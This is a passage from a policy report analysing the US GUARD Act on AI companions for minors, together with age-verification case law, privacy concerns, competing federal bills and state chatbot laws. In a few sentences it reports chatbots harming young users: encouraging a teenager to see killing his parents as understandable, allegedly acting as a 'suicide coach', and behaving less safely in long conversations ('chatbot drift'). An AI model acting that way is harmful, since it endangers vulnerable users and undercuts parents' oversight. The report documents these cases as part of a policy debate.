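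*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) helps supporters defend only part of the bill. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to that material and the burden on adults was incidental. A companion service that mostly produces such material would be in a similar position. NetChoice calls the ruling narrow and argues that the bill would block speech that minors are entitled to receive. That is a fair reading of both versions, since companions also discuss non-sexual subjects such as football or a bad day at school.

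Rulings from 2026 on other age-verification laws are also divided:

- In February, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law requiring social media companies to use "commercially reasonable" age checks and limit under-16s to an hour a day without parental permission. The judge found the law content-based because it exempted news, sports and games, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026). She also held that the checks burdened adults' access to speech, as Law360's *Judge* (2026) reported. Both points help opponents.
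- In March, the Ninth Circuit appeal court said NetChoice had not shown that California's age-estimation requirement was unconstitutional on its face, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). This helps supporters defend age checks, but the ruling did not concern a ban on minors.
- In June, a judge blocked the age-verification and parental-consent provisions of a Nebraska social media law but left in place a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). This supports the argument that Congress has less restrictive options.
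- In July, the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law requiring parental permission for most app downloads by minors while lawsuits continue, as Totenberg and Martin (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, reported. A district judge had compared the law to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door, in a ruling published by FindLaw. The Supreme Court's order helps supporters in practice but doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

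The most useful ruling for supporters is the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (June 2026). The court rejected a challenge to an Ohio law requiring social media platforms to get a parent's consent before letting a child under 16 open an account. Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion applied strict scrutiny and still found for Ohio. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) objects that Clay accepted findings of a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harm instead of requiring a direct causal link, as *Brown* did. If other courts are as lenient, the incomplete evidence about companions might be enough.

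But Clay approved parental consent because he thought the danger lay in children's "unsupervised use", according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. The GUARD Act would also forbid supervised use, so his reasoning does not fit it well. The court also rejected a claim that Ohio's law was too vague, according to the law blog internetcases. But that law covers sites with features such as profiles and contact lists, which are easier to identify than an "emotional interaction". The second judge in the majority wrote separately, the third dissented, and NetChoice is preparing a petition to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

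Critics also object that age checks would take away adults' anonymity. John Coleman of FIRE, writing in RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), asked whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if that meant giving up their anonymity. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that takes no position on the bill, raised the same concern about political dissent and sensitive medical questions. Both commented after the markup but described age checks for chatbots in general, as in the introduced version. Under the reported version, the person in Coleman's example could still consult a general assistant anonymously, provided it was not a companion, but adults would have to prove their age to use a companion.

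Coleman also objects that the compulsory notices are government-imposed speech. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies warn minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). NetChoice (2026) makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against Minnesota's warnings. But since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient toward laws that require a business to state purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own services. A notice that a chatbot is not human fits that description much better than a disputed health warning. The notice about professional services is more vulnerable to challenge, because a company that sells a chatbot for tax or legal questions would have to say that it provides no such service.

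The rewritten crimes are easier to defend than the old ones. Coleman attacked a ban on chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain speech, but both verbs come from the introduced version. The reported version's "solicits, induces, or coerces" is closer to conduct that governments can punish. Its sexual-content offence is still weak because the legal test for material that is obscene for minors exempts works with serious literary or other value for them, and the bill makes no such exception for a chatbot that "erotically describes" sexual conduct. A judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That suggests courts may be open to laws against sexual harm from AI, but it does little to justify excluding minors from every AI companion.

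### Privacy, access and accuracy

A companion company might receive a scan of a driving licence, card details, a photograph of the user's face, or only confirmation from Apple or Google that the account holder is an adult, depending on the check it chose. In its letter on the bill as introduced, NetChoice called the resulting databases a "honeypot" for criminals. On the day of the markup, it added in *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* that over 430 privacy and security experts had warned about identity checks for digital tools.

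Breaches at such firms have already happened. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2025), writing about a different chatbot bill, cited a 2024 breach at the facial-recognition company Outabox that exposed more than a million records. It also named AU10TIX, which verifies identities for Uber and other platforms. In a letter on other age-verification bills, EFF (2026) cited a breach at the chat service Discord. Discord said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained identity photographs that about 70,000 users had submitted to contest decisions about their age.

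The bill's data limits address part of this objection. Under the reported version, a company that relies on an app store or operating system does not need to hold a copy of anyone's licence. NetChoice exaggerates when it says government officials would sift through the data, since neither version provides for that. Its concern about millions of children's documents also applies less to the reported version, because a minor gains nothing by submitting one.

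Security rules cannot guarantee that hackers will fail. The introduced version required companies to re-verify users periodically, which EFF pointed out means either keeping the age-verification data or collecting it again. The reported version keeps this requirement. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* overstated the problem by reporting that users would need to show proof every time they talked to a companion. A company could also link a verified name to months of intimate conversation, and the bill's security rules, which are written for age-verification data, do not clearly protect the chats. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the reported version but said he wanted to "fine-tune" the age-verification section.

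A face scan can estimate age without documents, but it makes mistakes. In *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, R Street, a free-market think tank, read the introduced version as barring companies from merely estimating age. Neither version expressly forbids this, but the reported version's "reasonable certainty" standard would be hard to meet for users near 18. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, reported that the average error of facial age estimation on a large set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years.

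An average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age and are equally large at every age. By this rough calculation, 16-year-olds and 20-year-olds are each about half a standard deviation from the threshold of 18.

| Company accepts anyone who looks at least | 16-year-olds wrongly accepted, per 1,000 | 20-year-olds wrongly rejected, per 1,000 | 30-year-olds wrongly rejected, per 1,000 |
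|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 300 | about 300 | about 1 |
| 25 | about 10 | about 900 | about 100 |

Newer software may do better, and actual errors vary with the person and the quality of the photograph. But a company that sets the threshold high enough to exclude most 16-year-olds will still have to ask most 20-year-olds for other proof. Documents are more accurate about the person they name, but a teenager can borrow a parent's card or licence. ITIF notes that young people can easily get round many kinds of check, and that the more accurate methods create greater privacy risks.

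Some adults have no other proof of age. EFF says that millions of Americans lack current government identification, an account at a major bank or stable access to digital identity systems, though it doesn't estimate how many lack all three. The reported version's longer list helps people who have an expired licence but a verified bank account, though it does less for those who have never had identification to show a bank, Apple or Google. EFF also says that abuse survivors, undocumented immigrants and transgender people often avoid systems that make them disclose their identity. A 20-year-old without documents whose face looks too young would lose access to every companion that relied on these checks, and neither version gives users a right to appeal.

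## The bill in Congress and the competing proposals

A Senate committee approved the GUARD Act with no votes against it, but as of early December 2026 the full Senate had apparently not yet voted on it. By then another Senate committee had approved a bill that would let minors use chatbots with a parent's consent, the House had passed its own rules for chatbots, and several states had enacted laws.

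### From draft to Senate calendar

Hawley was circulating a draft by 14 October 2025, four weeks after the hearing with the families. He wanted sponsors from both parties and both chambers, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*. A source told Axios that measures focused on harm to children had a good chance of passing, although the White House and the Republican-led Congress generally supported AI development.

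Hawley introduced the bill two weeks later and had eleven cosponsors by 10 December, as his office announced in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). They ranged from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. Outside supporters included the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, and RAINN, which campaigns against sexual violence. The U.S. Senate's May 2026 print of the bill lists nineteen cosponsors, thirteen Democrats and six Republicans.

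The Judiciary Committee approved the rewritten bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Hawley called it "very modest" and said he had sometimes thought it should go much further, as Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. He also complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The rewrite had already dropped age checks for ordinary chatbots, the provision companies disliked most.

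On the same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. Both chambers can work on a proposal at once this way, but they must pass identical text, so they would have to settle the differences in how the two bills define an AI companion. Earlier children's bills had stalled in the House despite overwhelming Senate support. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, passed the Senate 91–3 in the previous Congress but never became law.

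Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, reported the GUARD Act to the Senate on 11 May without a written report, and the Senate placed the bill on its calendar. The calendar lists bills ready for debate but sets no date for them. The majority leader, John Thune, largely decides when they are debated.

### Waiting for a vote

After the committee vote, Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill to the floor immediately and threatened to force it there if he did not. Any senator can ask the chamber to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks the request. Otherwise, most bills need floor time and 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Hawley and his cosponsors accounted for 20 votes.

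ITIF described the bill as still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of June, and news coverage up to mid-November shows no sign of a vote or of a formal objection to one. In September, the two lead sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill, S. 2938. It would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

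The politics of AI had become harder by then. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any AI solution to reach a vote soon. Both men were responding to warnings about the most powerful AI models, not children's chatbots, but Senate leaders reluctant to debate a bill on those models may not make time for the GUARD Act either.

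Supporters of children's online safety bills also tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill to which members attach unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. In June, Grassley and Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, filed several of their own priorities as amendments. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* named two of them: the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes, and the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host images of child sexual abuse. The article did not name the GUARD Act, although Durbin cosponsors it.

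By 17 November, the senators in charge of the Senate's defence bill had included a Hawley–Durbin measure on victims' lawsuits in their package of changes, known as a manager's amendment. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, again did not mention the GUARD Act. Hawley and Durbin had also just introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration. Hawley was therefore still working on children's safety, but the measure with a realistic route to passage before the end of the year concerned lawsuits, not companions. Even Senate approval would not have guaranteed a House vote. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January, and the House had still not considered it in November.

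The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The unanimous committee vote would not carry over. Hawley could introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would get a new number and have to go through committee again. He would also need to sign up cosponsors again, without Durbin, who is retiring.

### Letting minors in under safeguards

The main alternative to a ban is to let minors use chatbots but make companies add protections and give parents control. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, lead this effort in the Senate. ITIF makes the fullest argument for this approach.

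In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) rejects the common comparison of chatbots to cigarettes and alcohol. Those products harm children because every brand contains the same dangerous substances. Chatbots differ from one another, and a company can change how its chatbot behaves, so a law can target the documented harms and leave the rest alone.

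ITIF also argues that parents know better than Congress what their child can handle. Two 16-year-olds may differ widely in maturity, and both differ from a 13-year-old, but the GUARD Act treats all three alike. This is the most persuasive part of the case for older teenagers, who would go from no access to full access when they turn 18.

A ban could also take away a source of mental-health advice that some teenagers use. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for such advice, and notes that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals. These figures make it risky to assume that a teenager who loses an AI companion will find a person to talk to instead, although they don't establish that chatbots help.

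A ban could also backfire for teenagers who get round it, because they would get adult accounts without the protections a company might build for minors. ITIF prefers a system that requires no documents. A parent would turn on a "child flag" once in the settings of a phone or computer, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This would be simple and private, but it would not protect children whose parents never turned it on.

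### How family accounts would work

Cruz and Schatz put much of this into the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), which they introduced with John Curtis and Adam Schiff on 28 April 2026, two days before the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a one-page summary of the bill, sets out different rules for two age groups:

- A child under 13 could use an AI chatbot only through a "family account" involving a parent.
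- For a teenager aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before opening an account. The family could then choose a family account or a separate teen account.

Safety features in a family account would start at their most protective settings, and parents could review them. In a separate teen account, those settings would be fixed. The features would limit the length of conversations and how much the chatbot remembers, turn off rewards and notifications, and block payments. The limits on conversation length are partly a response to "chatbot drift", the tendency of a chatbot to behave less safely as a conversation gets longer. The bill would also ban targeted advertising based on minors' data and order a study of chatbots' effects on children's relationships and mental health.

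The Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 5 August. In *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said this version would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer a suicidal child to crisis services and alert the parents if the child had a family account.

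Supporters of the GUARD Act reply that parents have already tried to control chatbots and failed. Hawley told Fox News that the bereaved and injured families were "all engaged parents". One mother, Mandi Furniss, said chatbots had told her teenager that killing his parents "would be an understandable response" to limits on his screen time. If her account is right, the chatbots undermined the parental controls that were supposed to make them safe.

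This is a good objection to the controls parents had in 2023 and 2024, but a weaker one to the CHATBOT Act. A family account would have let Jane Doe, the Texas mother who testified to the Senate, read her son's conversations. Under the consent rule, she would also have learned that he wanted to use the app, provided he gave his real age. The harder problem for Cruz and Schatz is children's attachment to chatbots. A parent could shorten conversations and restrict the chatbot's memory, but no feature in the committee's summary targets simulated affection, which is what the GUARD Act's supporters most want to keep away from children.

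EFF opposes the CHATBOT Act for almost the opposite reason, that it gives parents too much power to monitor their children. Five days before the committee amended the bill, Mullin (2026) objected in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that companies would have to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, tools to analyse them "at scale", and an alert if the teenager tried to get round the controls. A 17-year-old can borrow a library book or search Google without a parent's permission, and EFF sees no reason to require permission to ask an AI assistant the same question.

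The stored conversations would also attract hackers and lawyers. ITIF likes the bill's emphasis on parents but shares the concern about logs, because teenagers ask chatbots about sexuality, health and relationships, which they may not feel safe discussing at home. The record that would have warned Doe could also expose a gay teenager to a hostile parent. An alert limited to signs of suicide or abuse would reveal less than a full transcript, but it would depend on software detecting those signs.

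EFF's other complaint is about age checks. The bill says it does not require them, but its duties apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and a company that guesses wrong may be liable. EFF expects many companies to demand identification or face scans to avoid that risk. They would also need a way to confirm that the consenting adult is the teenager's parent. These checks could affect more people under the CHATBOT Act than under the reported version of the GUARD Act, because the CHATBOT Act covers general assistants as well as companions. EFF would prefer regulators to enforce existing laws on children's privacy and deceptive products.

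### The other bills

The Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) at the same meeting. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2026. It would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long chatbots can keep and use memories of minors' conversations. Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer period, because memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory was a risk to children, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. A companion chatbot that forgets its user each week could not easily simulate a lasting relationship, so memory limits might weaken attachment even without a ban on companions.

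The House put its chatbot rules into the KIDS Act, a large package on children's online safety that it passed 267–117 on 29 June 2026. The package includes Erin Houchin's SAFE BOTs Act. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says Houchin's bill sets rules for how chatbots treat their users, whereas Hawley's limits who may use them.

| Bill | Chatbots covered | Ban or safeguards for minors | Age checks |
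|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, reported version | Companions for the ban; all chatbots for disclosures and crimes | Ban on companions | Mandatory for companions |
| CHATBOT Act | Chatbots in general | Parental consent, family accounts, protective settings | Not expressly required, but companies may need them |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbots in general | Limits on advertising and memory | Companies would need some way to identify minors |
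| KIDS Act, chatbot provisions | Chatbots, with an exception for shopping assistants | Parental controls and crisis referrals | Not expressly required, but companies may need them |

The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act would both leave stricter state rules in force. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the final KIDS Act, called it "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). But Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who both sponsor KOSA and the GUARD Act, opposed the House package because it left out KOSA's duty to prevent harm. The House and Senate were therefore divided over children's safety before they had compared their chatbot rules.

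Some of the bills could become law together. If Congress passed both the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, a 15-year-old could use a general assistant with a parent's consent but could not use a companion at all. The two bills conflict only where a parent wants to approve a companion, which the GUARD Act would forbid. Cruz, who wrote the CHATBOT Act, also voted for the GUARD Act.

Still, several lawmakers have moved towards safeguards. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, first proposed barring minors from AI companions unless a parent registered the account. In July 2026, he replaced that rule with self-reported ages, parental contact details and protective settings. Foushee, who leads the GUARD Act in the House, introduced a separate chatbot bill the same month.

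Despite the GUARD Act's 22–0 vote, senators do not all agree about compulsory age checks. At the August meeting, the Commerce Committee approved the two chatbot bills by voice vote but split 15–13 along party lines on a bill requiring pornography sites to verify ages. The 15–13 vote did not count because too few senators were present.

### What states already require

By Ambrose's count, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026. California's SB 243 is among the best known of those already enacted. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, and to report the number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must also tell minors that the chatbot is not human. Washington and Oregon have taken a similar approach to suicidal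 users.

These laws let minors keep using companions, but they also require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help, which neither version of Hawley's bill does. In California, that requirement protects adults too.

The GUARD Act would preserve state laws "at least as protective" as itself, but it does not explain how to compare it with a law like California's, which protects users more in a crisis but does less to keep minors out. A company could probably obey both by excluding minors and offering crisis referrals to everyone else.

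California's legislature passed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Utah instead regulates mental-health chatbots by involving licensed therapists in their development and requiring tests to show that they are no riskier than therapy with a person. The reported version of the GUARD Act might still bar Utah teenagers from using chatbots that pass those tests.

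An NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), found that Google was helping to draft chatbot bills around the country while pushing for loopholes. Technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

Exempting a shop's help bot is defensible, because it spares the retailer some paperwork and exposes few children to danger. Exempting a general assistant because its maker does not market it as a companion would be much harder to defend, since Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach". A federal law would reduce the value of exemptions won from state legislatures, because its definitions would apply nationwide, and companies would then have a reason to concentrate their lobbying on those definitions.

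### The fight over preemption

Companies that operate nationally generally prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. Some in Congress and the White House have tried to offer them a single rule in exchange for new protections.

Blackburn included the GUARD Act in a draft federal AI framework in March 2026. By June, she and the White House were negotiating a narrower deal. The administration would support KOSA, age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, in return for Congress overriding some state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that free-speech groups objected. Axios did not name the GUARD Act among the terms, and it is unclear whether the age-verification requirements would have covered AI companions.

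The talks ran into trouble because children's safety groups did not want to lose state laws, the House and Senate disagreed about key provisions, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how many state laws to override. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and displace state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Thune was also working on an unpublished AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

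For children who use companions, the details of any such deal could matter more than whether S. 3062 passes. A deal that overrode state chatbot laws without adding federal rules for companions would leave these children with less protection than they have now. An exception for state child-safety laws would avoid that, but it would also keep many of the differing state rules that companies want to escape.
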